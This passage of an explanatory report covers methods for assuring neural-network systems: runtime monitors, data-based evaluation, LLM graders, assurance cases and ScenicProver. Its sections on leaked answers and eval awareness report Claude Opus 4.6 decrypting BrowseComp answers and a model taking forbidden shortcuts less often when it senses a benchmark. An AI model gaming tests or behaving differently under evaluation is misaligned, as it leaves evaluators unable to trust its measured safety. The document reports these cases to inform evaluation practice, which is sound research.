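| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Network and lidar monitor | 0 | 1 |
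| Network and lidar monitor that also uses lane markings | 0 | 7 |

The plain lidar monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car nine times out of ten for an obstacle that was not in its way. To fix this, the improved version gets the lane markings from the untrusted network. Bansal and colleagues prove that this version is still safe when the network misses an obstacle, provided the markings are right. They rule out using any output that the network's obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

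This solution is clever, but its weak point is the assumption about the markings. The same model produces both the markings and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so glare could spoil both. The proof does not cover that case, and the plain lidar monitor would handle it better.

Stopping is also a crude response. In a different simulator, Bansal and colleagues passed the location of the missed obstacle to the planner so it could choose a new path. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that work on run-time assurance has focused on collisions and local manoeuvres. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after carrying out a command.

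### Monitoring the network itself

The rules so far concern the car or aircraft. Other monitors look for signs that the network is about to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compare three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- **Operating conditions.** A rule checks six numbers about the aircraft's position and attitude, for example that it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees.
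- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A statistical check measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is outside the range usual in training.
- **Signs of error inside the network.** During training, the monitor records the network's internal values for correct detections and draws boxes around groups of them. Values outside every box later raise an alarm.

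The first monitor is easy to verify but cannot detect fog, because fog does not change the aircraft's position. The second may detect fog, but it can reject unfamiliar images that the network would handle correctly and miss errors on images that look ordinary. The third is meant to detect the errors themselves, but it has to infer them from numbers whose meaning nobody knows. Dario and colleagues recommend combining all three, and they judge each monitor by the dangerous images it rejects, the dangerous images it lets through and the safe images it rejects. All three monitors check one input at a time, unlike statistics that track drift across a whole fleet.

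The simplest monitor flags low-confidence outputs, but networks are often wrong with high confidence. *TRIM* (2026), on monitors for lidar-based detectors, notes that a detector that misses an object may produce no candidate detection, which leaves no confidence score to check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) instead compares the detector with a large general-purpose vision model to predict when the detector has missed a person. This may catch failures that the detector's own signals don't reveal, but it adds a second network that nobody can prove correct.

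Geometry offers a more independent check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. A neural network marks known points on the runway, such as its corners, and estimates the uncertainty of each. Four corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation take only six numbers, so the corners have to be consistent with one another. The monitor rejects the result if no position and orientation of the aircraft could explain where the network marked the corners. It can miss an error that shifts all four corners to the left by the same amount, because they still look like a runway seen from a slightly different angle.

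Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a guarantee. Suppose engineers have 999 labelled images that they did not use for training, and want the monitor to keep the right label 99% of the time. For each image, they subtract from 1 the probability that the network gave to the correct label. They sort these scores and take the 990th smallest, because 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990. If that score is 0.92, the monitor will keep every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.08. If the network then gives "shadow" 0.85 and "pedestrian" 0.15, the monitor keeps both labels, and the car can slow down.

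The method works for any network, regardless of its size or accuracy. But the guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the 999, so if those were all taken in summer, it no longer holds when it snows. The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 1% of them show pedestrians at dusk, the monitor could drop the right label for all of those and still reach 99%.

Temporal rules can monitor a network's outputs too. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor called FAME checks an object detector against rules about the confidence and consistency of its detections. In 100 challenging scenarios, the detector failed 31 times without internal warning. In one of these failures, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. FAME caught 29 of the 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. These results are good, but the samples are small, so the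 true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%, and by the 3/N rule the false alarm rate could be as high as 3% of scenarios.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can have a high detection rate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a network processes 100,000 inputs and gets 100 of them wrong. The monitor detects 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct outputs:

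| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Network right | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The monitor misses 5 errors, and only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. At ten images a second, the network processes 100,000 images in less than three hours, and the monitor raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A car that braked hard each time would endanger everyone behind it.

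Improving the network makes the alarms even less reliable. With 10 errors instead of 100, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real, because the number of false alarms would stay the same. The monitor needs a far lower false alarm rate. At 0.01%, with the original 100 errors, there would be about 10 false alarms, and 90% of alarms would be real. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 correct outputs without a false alarm, and a monitor with a stricter threshold usually misses more errors.

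Engineers can also make the system respond only after an alarm has lasted for several images. This removes brief false alarms, but waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. A milder response than stopping may be better. In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, the order to slow down allowed time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' results to become more certain, which reduced unnecessary stops.

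### When monitoring is not enough

Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft can stop while taxiing but not in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause the crash it was trying to avoid. If the network was chosen because no conventional program can do the job, the system may have nothing adequate to switch to.

The monitor also has to detect whatever its rule mentions. "Stop before any obstacle" works with lidar because the monitor doesn't need to identify the obstacle. "Give way to a pedestrian who is about to cross" requires recognising pedestrians and guessing their intentions, which usually takes another neural network. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the monitored network. For obstacles they sometimes can, but even the guarantee of Bansal and colleagues assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving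 away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by giving commands to other software, are easier to monitor in this respect. A command to delete a file or change a flight plan is text with a fixed structure, so a rule checker can parse it without a camera. *GURU* (2026) places a rules engine between language-model agents and validated engineering software, dividing the roles as Simplex does. Such a checker can reliably block an agent from writing outside its own folder, for instance, but it can't easily detect when a permitted command is a mistake, because that depends on what the user wanted.

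Finally, a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. It compares a rule-based monitor, which runs on a single processor core, with language models that act as judges. The driving model makes ten plans a second, so a monitor has a tenth of a second to assess each one. If a judge took one second, a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres before the judge finished.

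## The case for measurement on data, including language models

Engineers can measure a model on data without the precise specification that a solver needs or the vehicle equations that a simulator needs. They collect inputs, run the model on them and score the outputs. As with simulation, the model can be any size. A larger model takes more compute to run, but it doesn't have to be run more times.

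Most of the evidence about language models comes from measurement. Nobody has written a specification of a good answer that a solver could check, and the proofs so far cover tiny changes to small models such as GPT-2. But people can still score answers without such a specification. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, gives two reasons for automating this scoring: a program can handle far more answers than people can, and it treats every model the same way.

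### What runs without people

Suppose a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector. A script can run the new network on 10,000 labelled images of pedestrians, count the misses, and block the release if there are more than a set limit. People still have to collect and label the images and set the limit.

The script can also compare subgroups, which exposes problems that the overall score hides. If 9,500 of the images show daylight and the network finds 99% of those pedestrians, but only 80% of those in the 500 dusk images, the overall score is still 98%. The 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, but for a subgroup of 20 images the margin would be about 18 points. A script that compares a hundred subgroups at the usual 5% significance level will also flag about five by chance. It can only compare subgroups that someone has labelled, so it would not reveal TaxiNet's trouble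 with the aircraft's shadow unless the images were labelled for shadows.

After an update, the script should compare the two versions image by image. Suppose the new network finds 90 pedestrians that the old one missed, but misses 60 that the old one found. The score rises by 0.3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but an engineer still has 60 new failures to examine. If all 60 of those pedestrians are children, the update may be a mistake.

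Calibration needs its own calculation. A car might slow down when the detector is unsure, which only works if the detector's confidence means something. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The script sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

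where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. For 1,000 predictions in two groups:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.07. In the first group, the stated confidence implies 60 errors, but there were 90.

A network can have a low ECE and still perform poorly. If nine images in ten contain no pedestrian, a network that always outputs "no pedestrian" with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero. Averaging within a group can also hide a problem. The 600 predictions might consist of 500 in daylight with 93% accuracy and 100 at dusk with 45%, which also gives 85% overall. The ISO/IEC draft lists several alternatives to ECE, including maximum calibration error, which is the error of the worst group (0.10 here). That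 would not reveal the low accuracy at dusk either, so the script has to calculate calibration separately for each subgroup.

Once the cars are on the road, there are no labels, so a drift detector compares the new inputs with the old ones. One common measure, the population stability index, takes each category's new share minus its old share, multiplies that by the logarithm of their ratio, and adds up the results. If dark images rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the index is

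0.2 × ln(0.4/0.2) − 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.20.

The index is zero when the mix is unchanged, and many teams start to investigate when it reaches somewhere between 0.1 and 0.25. But like a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, the index does not show whether the network is making more errors. To find out, people have to label a sample of recent images so the script can run the evaluation again.

### Inside an evaluation framework

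Scoring is harder for language models because there are many ways to write a correct answer. *Inspect* is an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs. It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and works with over 20 model providers. Each evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and the framework records everything in a log.

One example is SimpleQA, a dataset of short factual questions, each paired with its correct answer. The solver (unrelated to the solvers used in proofs) is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. Here it just sends the question. The scorer then asks a language model whether the answer matches the correct one. The whole evaluation takes about a dozen lines of code, and an evaluator can test a different model by changing one option in the command.

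Other tasks can be graded without a model. For multiple-choice questions, the scorer compares the chosen letter with the correct one. In a security exercise, the solver is an agent that can run commands on an isolated computer to find a hidden piece of text, and the scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains it. The example allows three attempts. If a model had an independent 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it would pass 87.5% of the time, so the score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of attempts.

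The log matters because a score can be wrong for mundane reasons, such as formatting. In one of Inspect's mathematics examples, the scorer looks for a line that begins with "ANSWER:" and marks the response wrong if there isn't one, even if the solution is correct. A reader would notice this in the log but not from the percentage alone. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the grader's log too, and to record the model's exact version, provider and settings, since different providers can serve the same model with different capabilities. It also advises them to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another.

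Inspect can report a standard error with each score, but evaluators have to decide which uncertainty it should measure. Asking each of 200 questions ten times reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from which 200 questions are in the test. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, addresses this with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and predicts accuracy on similar questions outside the test. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks and often got more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods give.

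### How far model graders agree with people

When a model grades the answers, the reliability of the score depends on the grading. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong model graders agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also lists known faults, including that the order of the answers can affect the verdict when graders compare two of them, and that graders tend to favour their own writing. One of Inspect's defaults is therefore questionable, because the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another grader.

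Evidence from 2025 on language models as judges was mixed. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies in which models such as GPT-4 often agreed closely with people, and another study in which models grading computer code gave inconsistent verdicts.

The 2026 results suggest that graders do best when there is an official answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader checked answers to legal questions against the official ones and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Most disagreements arose because the grader was stricter than people. In 10.8% of all cases it failed an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it passed one that people rejected. The tested model therefore scored 62.1% according to the grader and 72.0% according to people, a gap that would decide whether it met a release threshold of 70%.

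Evaluators can correct for the grader's errors by having people mark a random sample of the answers, then adding the share that the grader wrongly failed and subtracting the share it wrongly passed: 62.1 + 10.8 − 0.9 = 72.0. Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests, uses this idea and also calculates the uncertainty. The grader can then mark thousands of answers while people mark a few hundred. But the correction may not work for another model, whose answers could go wrong in different ways.

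Language models agree with human markers much less where marking takes judgement. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that, on structured questions, the models agreed with human markers close to as well as human markers agreed with each other. On essays, the models' ranking was unrelated to the human one. Showing the models marked examples brought their scores closer to the human scores overall, but the scores still didn't separate stronger essays from weaker ones.

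Similar average marks can hide disagreement on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, and an automated grader and people both marked its answers from 0 to 2. The grader averaged 1.67 and people averaged 1.63 on whether answers were grounded in the source documents, but their agreement on individual answers was only 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On correctness, their agreement was 0.14, and the grader gave higher marks than people did.

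Supporters reply that people disagree too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the correlation between the grader and people was 0.58 for image generation but below 0.2 for two writing tasks, and the human raters agreed with one another about as little. This is a fair defence of the grader, but a score that depends so heavily on who marks it still shouldn't decide whether a model is released.

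Language-model graders also differ from one another more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark essays from a collection of 2,377. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but on a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart. Repeating the marking made a grader more consistent with itself, but still less accurate than people. A developer who upgrades the grader between two evaluations could therefore see a different score even if the tested model hasn't changed. The developer can use the logs to have the new grader mark the old answers.

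Ideally, most validation studies would use answers written by models, since those are what graders usually mark. In *BenGER* (2026), a study on German law, the grader's marks for a correct result correlated with people's marks at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by language models. The study had few reviewers, but a grader that does well on people's answers still needs a separate check before it marks a language model's.

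### Questions the data leave out

A score describes performance on inputs like those in the test. As with any sampling, it gives no protection against an attacker. The International Network adds that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. For example, counting correct answers to medical questions is easier than judging whether a chatbot should have told a worried user to see a doctor.

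Supporters answer that the data can improve over time. Engineers can add each failure from real use to the test set, and drift detection can show when the set is out of date. They can also build tests around their own use of the system. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for this. These replies are good where failures are frequent and do little harm, but weaker for a rare failure that kills someone, because the test set improves only after the accident.

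Leaked answers can also inflate a test score. If a model can answer 60% of questions like those in a test, but has memorised a tenth of the test's answers from its training data, it will score about 64% and may outscore a better model. Answers can leak during the test too. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), its answers have appeared online in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

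The obvious remedy for leakage is to keep the questions secret. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. This should work well, but outsiders can't check the hidden questions for mistakes, so they have to trust NIST's quality control. Evaluators can also turn off web access for tests that don't need it.

### When a model recognises a test

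Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, whereas a pedestrian detector should process the same image the same way in a test as on the road. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, 746 in all, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation was 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result.

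*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they detected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one, in a direction that depended on whether the description was correct.

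The newest models may differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The figures for its predecessor were 57% and 53%. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the drop fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the objective matters. But here the test would make the model look safer than it is. Since the error can go in either direction, evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

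Supporters' best reply is to measure the gap, which OpenAI has begun to track. That requires records of real use, which an outside evaluator rarely has and which don't exist for an unreleased model. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a partial solution. They take real conversations with an older model, delete its last reply and have the new model write another, which makes the test look much more like ordinary use. However, Li and colleagues found that the older model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages.

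## The case for combining evidence in one framework

Proof, simulation, monitoring and measurement each cover only part of a system. For an emergency brake, engineers might have a proof about the controller, test-track data on the brakes, 10,000 labelled images for the pedestrian detector and a few thousand simulated drives. None of these alone shows that the car will stop in time. Supporters of integrated frameworks expect that no single method will be enough for any system with a large neural network. They therefore want software that combines the partial results into one claim about the whole car that is no stronger than the results support. They also want to repeat only the affected checks when someone retrains the detector.

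Recent reviews treat the step from components to systems as a separate problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers models that predict how a system's surroundings will change, distinguishes evidence about the predictions from evidence about the resulting plans, the actions that follow and safety over long use. Evidence about the predictions can locate a defect, but it doesn't show whether the defect leads to a bad decision. For example, a detector that places a pedestrian half a metre too far away may do no harm at 10 km/h but cause a collision at 50 km/h. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls combining such evidence the central scientific problem, and warns against merging proofs, statistics and field observations into a single confidence score.

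### Assurance cases and contracts

An assurance case sets out the argument so that a reviewer can check it. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe its six elements. For an emergency brake, they could look like this:

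- a goal, which is a claim such as "the car stops before any stationary obstacle"
- a strategy for dividing the goal into smaller ones, such as arguing about each component in turn
- a solution, meaning evidence such as a proof or a test report
- context, such as the roads and speeds the claim covers
- an assumption, such as "all hazards have been identified"
- a justification, such as the reason for choosing a particular test distance.

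Engineers keep dividing goals until evidence can support each one directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler notation for its templates, with only claims, arguments and evidence.

A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. Contracts let a program check some of the steps, because the guarantee of one component has to satisfy the assumption of the next. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at no more than 50 km/h:

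| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Daylight | Ten times a second, it estimates the distance to within 1 metre |
| Controller | The estimate is within 1 metre of the truth | It orders full braking while the obstacle is still at least 22 metres away |
| Brakes | Dry road, and an order to brake fully | After at most 0.4 seconds, the car slows at 6 metres per second squared |

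The car needs about 22 metres to stop. The distance estimate may be 1 metre too high, and the car travels 1.4 metres between readings. These add up to 24.4 metres, so a controller that brakes at an estimated 25 metres acts in time. Together, the three contracts imply that the car stops before the obstacle in daylight on a dry road, but they don't cover wet roads.

If the maker retrains the camera network, engineers only have to recheck the first contract. If the new network can be wrong by 3 metres, that contract fails and the total rises to 26.4 metres. The engineers then have to raise the controller's threshold and check it again, but the brake tests remain valid. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example for AI agents. When a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can find the contracts whose proofs use that policy.

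Real components don't always meet their contracts. Suppose the camera network meets its contract in 97% of drives, the brakes meet theirs in 99%, and the controller never fails. In the worst case, the failures never coincide, and both contracts hold in 97 + 99 − 100 = 96% of drives. This minimum holds even if the failures are related, but it drops as the chain gets longer. With ten components at 99% each, it is only 90%.

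### An emergency brake in ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this arithmetic and uses Scenic to generate the driving conditions. The main example is a simplified emergency brake. A car starts from rest, follows another at no more than 5.4 metres per second (19 km/h), and must always stay more than 5 metres behind it.

Three sensors estimate the distance to the car in front. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate to within 0.1 metres if that car is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser has the same guarantee when there is no rain or snow. The camera, which stands for a machine learning component, has no guarantee.

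A median filter outputs the middle of the three values. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, the radar gives 20.1 and the laser 19.9. If the camera gives 5 metres, the median is 19.9, and if it gives 80, the median is 20.1. The result is accurate as long as the radar and laser both are, however wrong the camera is.

The complete argument combines three kinds of evidence. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step:

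| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter outputs the middle value | Proof |
| The control system brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is too short | Proof |
| The radar and laser are accurate in their rated conditions | Assumption |
| The speedometer is exact | Assumption |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount in at least 99% of cases | Assumption, with 99.9% confidence |
| The estimated distance is accurate in all other conditions | Simulation |
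| If these claims hold, the car stays more than 5 metres behind | Proof |

Both sensors were within their rated conditions in about 35% of the scenes. ScenicProver can identify these scenes from the weather and the width of the car in front, so it counts them as passed without simulating them and uses all its computing time on the other 65%.

In 8 hours, it completed 3,643 valid simulations, of which 197 failed. Adding the 1,876 scenes that the proof covers gives 5,322 passes out of 5,519, or 96.4%. After allowing for sampling error, ScenicProver calculates that the distance estimate is accurate in at least 95.59% of scenes. Subtracting 1 percentage point for the brakes leaves a lower bound on safety of 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. When Vin and colleagues instead simulated all conditions for 8 hours, which they describe as testing the system as a whole, the bound was 91.55%, a figure ScenicProver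 exceeded in 15 minutes.

### How much the assumptions contribute

A gain of three percentage points is useful, but it depends on the assumed guarantees. If a real radar is less accurate than its manufacturer promises, the 94.59% no longer holds. The study also uses very simple sensor models that add an error to the true distance. The camera's error is a small amount of random noise, so no neural network processes an image. The study therefore demonstrates a way of combining evidence, but it can't show how well a learned camera system would perform. The 91.55% isn't really a test of the whole car either, because it relies on the same assumption about the brakes and the same proofs about the controller.

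The published counts raise a further doubt because the lower bound of 95.59% for the distance estimate is higher than the 93.88% success rate in the 3,594 valid runs that covered all conditions. If the radar and laser had always met their guarantees, every failure would have come from the other 65% of scenes. About 5.4% of runs failed there, so the overall failure rate should have been about 3.5%. It was 6.1%, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes failed to meet its assumed guarantee. Engineers could investigate this with little effort by also simulating a sample of the scenes that the proof is supposed to cover.

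In a second study, a simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind. It has to stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but approach them when it is too far away. It gets one position estimate from satellites and another from a camera and motion sensors. Vin and colleagues proved the contracts of the controllers and the median filter. They assumed that both position sensors are accurate in their rated conditions and that the drone follows commands closely enough. These conditions held in 53% of scenes. After 8 hours, the lower bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both with 99.9% confidence.

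No run failed in either analysis, so the bounds on the failure rate differ only because the number of runs counted differs. At 99.9% confidence, the 3/N rule, which bounds the failure rate after N runs without a failure, becomes 6.9/N. Testing the whole drone took 1,752 runs, which puts the failure rate below 0.39%. ScenicProver simulated 1,738 runs and added 1,980 that the proof covered, which lowers the bound to 0.19%. Running the ordinary tests for 16 hours instead of 8 would have given about the same bound without any assumptions about the sensors.

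### Keeping the argument up to date

Other frameworks focus on keeping the results cited in an assurance case current. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. The robot visits four points in order, slows down if radiation passes one threshold and stops if it passes a higher one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates quantities such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

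When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the PRISM2GSN plugin reruns PRISM, reads the results and writes a new GSN argument with one goal per property. Engineers can then open the argument in AdvoCATE. They still have to link other proofs about the robot by hand and label the claims that need monitoring while the robot is in use. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave updates from live monitors and support for learned components to future work.

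Yan and colleagues automate more of the process for software modelled in RoboChart, a language for describing robot controllers. An engineer fills in a template such as "when this event occurs, that event shall also be seen". Their tool turns the completed template into a formal statement, runs a suitable verifier and replaces the old result in the assurance case with the new one. If the check fails, the tool records the failure there, but the engineer has to look for the counterexample in the verifier's output.

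In tests on four robots, the added steps took less than 0.7 seconds in each case, while the verifier needed about 40 seconds for each check on a mail delivery robot. If the requirements change, someone has to fill in the templates again, but the other updates can run automatically. However, the largest of the four models has only 25 states, and all four describe ordinary control software.

The evidence for a learned component can also change because its surroundings change. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and gives the component a separate probabilistic contract for each. The system records the component's successes and failures in use, ideally while the component runs without controlling anything. If the system estimates a 70% probability that it was raining, it counts 0.7 of the observation towards rain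 and 0.3 towards dry weather.

Each contract also has an uncertainty, W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a pass-or-fail result. The uncertainty is 0.002 after 998 observations in clear daylight but 0.2 after 8 on rainy nights, so engineers can see where they need more data. They could not see this from a single failure rate for all conditions. Herd and colleagues tested the method on an object detector trained on driving images, but they have not yet combined the contracts of several components.

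All these methods require a signal that something has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without notice. The application's owner may then keep relying on evidence about a model no longer in use.

### Guidance that people apply

The best-known method for building an assurance case for a learned component is written guidance rather than software. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process that developers follow alongside their ordinary work. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the process has six stages and includes reusable patterns for the argument. The stages run from setting the component's safety requirements, through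 data, training and verification, to deployment. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system and its surroundings in eight stages, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation describes it as sitting above AMLAS.

People have to make most of the decisions, including which properties to check, because a solver can't choose them. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson explain that turning requirements into tests and mathematical properties takes knowledge of both the application and the technology. For a car, they consider robustness to changes in the weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast.

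*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the evidence that AMLAS requires as complex and resource-intensive to produce, with little tool support. But developers have applied similar methods to real learned components. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists several examples, including SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians.

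The approaches divide the work between software and people differently:

| Approach | Automated work | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Vin and colleagues (ScenicProver) | Running simulations, checking proofs, combining contracts, calculating the bound and writing out the assurance case | Dividing the system, writing the contracts and scenarios, supplying proofs and choosing assumptions |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues (PRISM2GSN) | Rerunning the model checker and rewriting the argument | Writing the model and properties, linking other proofs and adding labels for monitoring |
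| Yan and colleagues (RoboChart) | Writing formal statements, running verifiers and replacing evidence | Building the model and the initial argument, and entering requirements |
| Hawkins and colleagues (AMLAS) | None in the method itself | Following the process and producing the evidence, with whatever tools suit each stage |

ScenicProver is the only one of the four that calculates a probability for the whole system from different kinds of evidence. AMLAS covers whether the requirements and training data were right, which the others assume. A project could use AMLAS to decide what the contracts should require and ScenicProver to combine the results.

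### Where a combined argument can fail

A joint claim can be wrong because its pieces of evidence share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure. ScenicProver assumes that all its evidence is independent, but this assumption matters little when calculating the combined confidence. Two results with 99.9% confidence each give at least 99.8% together, even if they are dependent, because the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their error chances, 0.2%.

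Shared mistakes are more dangerous than independent ones. If two results come from a simulator that simulates rain poorly, both can be wrong at once, and the confidence figures won't reflect it. Claims about redundancy are especially sensitive to shared causes, since glare can blind two detectors at once. The results also have to cover the same mix of conditions. If the maker measured the 99% figure for the brakes on a dry track, engineers cannot combine it with camera results that include rain.

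An argument can also look complete while omitting a hazard. In the GSN example that Yan and colleagues reproduce, "All hazards have been identified" is an assumption, and no verifier checks it. If nobody thinks of a car braking hard for a shadow, the argument has no goal about shadows, and evidence can still support every goal it has.

The supporting goals that engineers list may not be enough to establish the goal above them. The mail robot's main requirement is that it delivers the mail. One supporting requirement is that, for each of eight offices, the probability of running out of power there is below 0.5. A robot that was certain to run out of power at one of the offices, with an equal chance at each, would meet this requirement because the probability for each office would be 12.5%. Another supporting requirement is met if there is just one possible path on which the robot doesn't get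 stuck. The mail robot was a demonstration of the software, not a real safety case, but it shows why automatic links and successful checks aren't enough to establish the main requirement. Yan and colleagues say that their method guarantees a complete structure, but that the adequacy of the claims is a separate matter.

Decomposition also takes effort. Engineers have to find contracts that are strong enough to imply the overall goal but weak enough for the components to satisfy. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the emergency brake's proofs by hand, although an AI coding tool wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. The work can be manageable for ordinary code. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports that seven assurance cases, which together cover the memory safety of 259 functions in C libraries, each took at most eight hours of human review.

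Learned components are harder to write contracts for because engineers may not find a useful guarantee to state. ScenicProver's camera has no such guarantee, so the 65% of scenes outside the other sensors' rated conditions still need simulation. A network that turns images directly into steering commands may contain no distance estimate for a contract to describe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends designing systems with explicit intermediate results, such as a list of objects and their positions. Engineers could then write contracts about these results, but they would still need evidence that the list matches what is on the road.

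## Can the requirement be written down?

A solver needs the requirement in mathematical form. Critics of proof doubt that anyone can supply it for the components that matter most. Carmakers use a neural network to find pedestrians because no engineer can list the patterns of pixels that show one. On this view, no one will ever write "detect every pedestrian" as a formula, so solvers can only prove other properties. In *Assured Autonomy*, a 2020 report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues had already called the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system "a significant bottleneck for verification".

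Supporters reply that a partial requirement can be worth proving even if nobody can write the full one. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) add in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that engineers have to write some requirements. Robustness, for example, concerns inputs outside the training data, so a network cannot learn it from the data alone.

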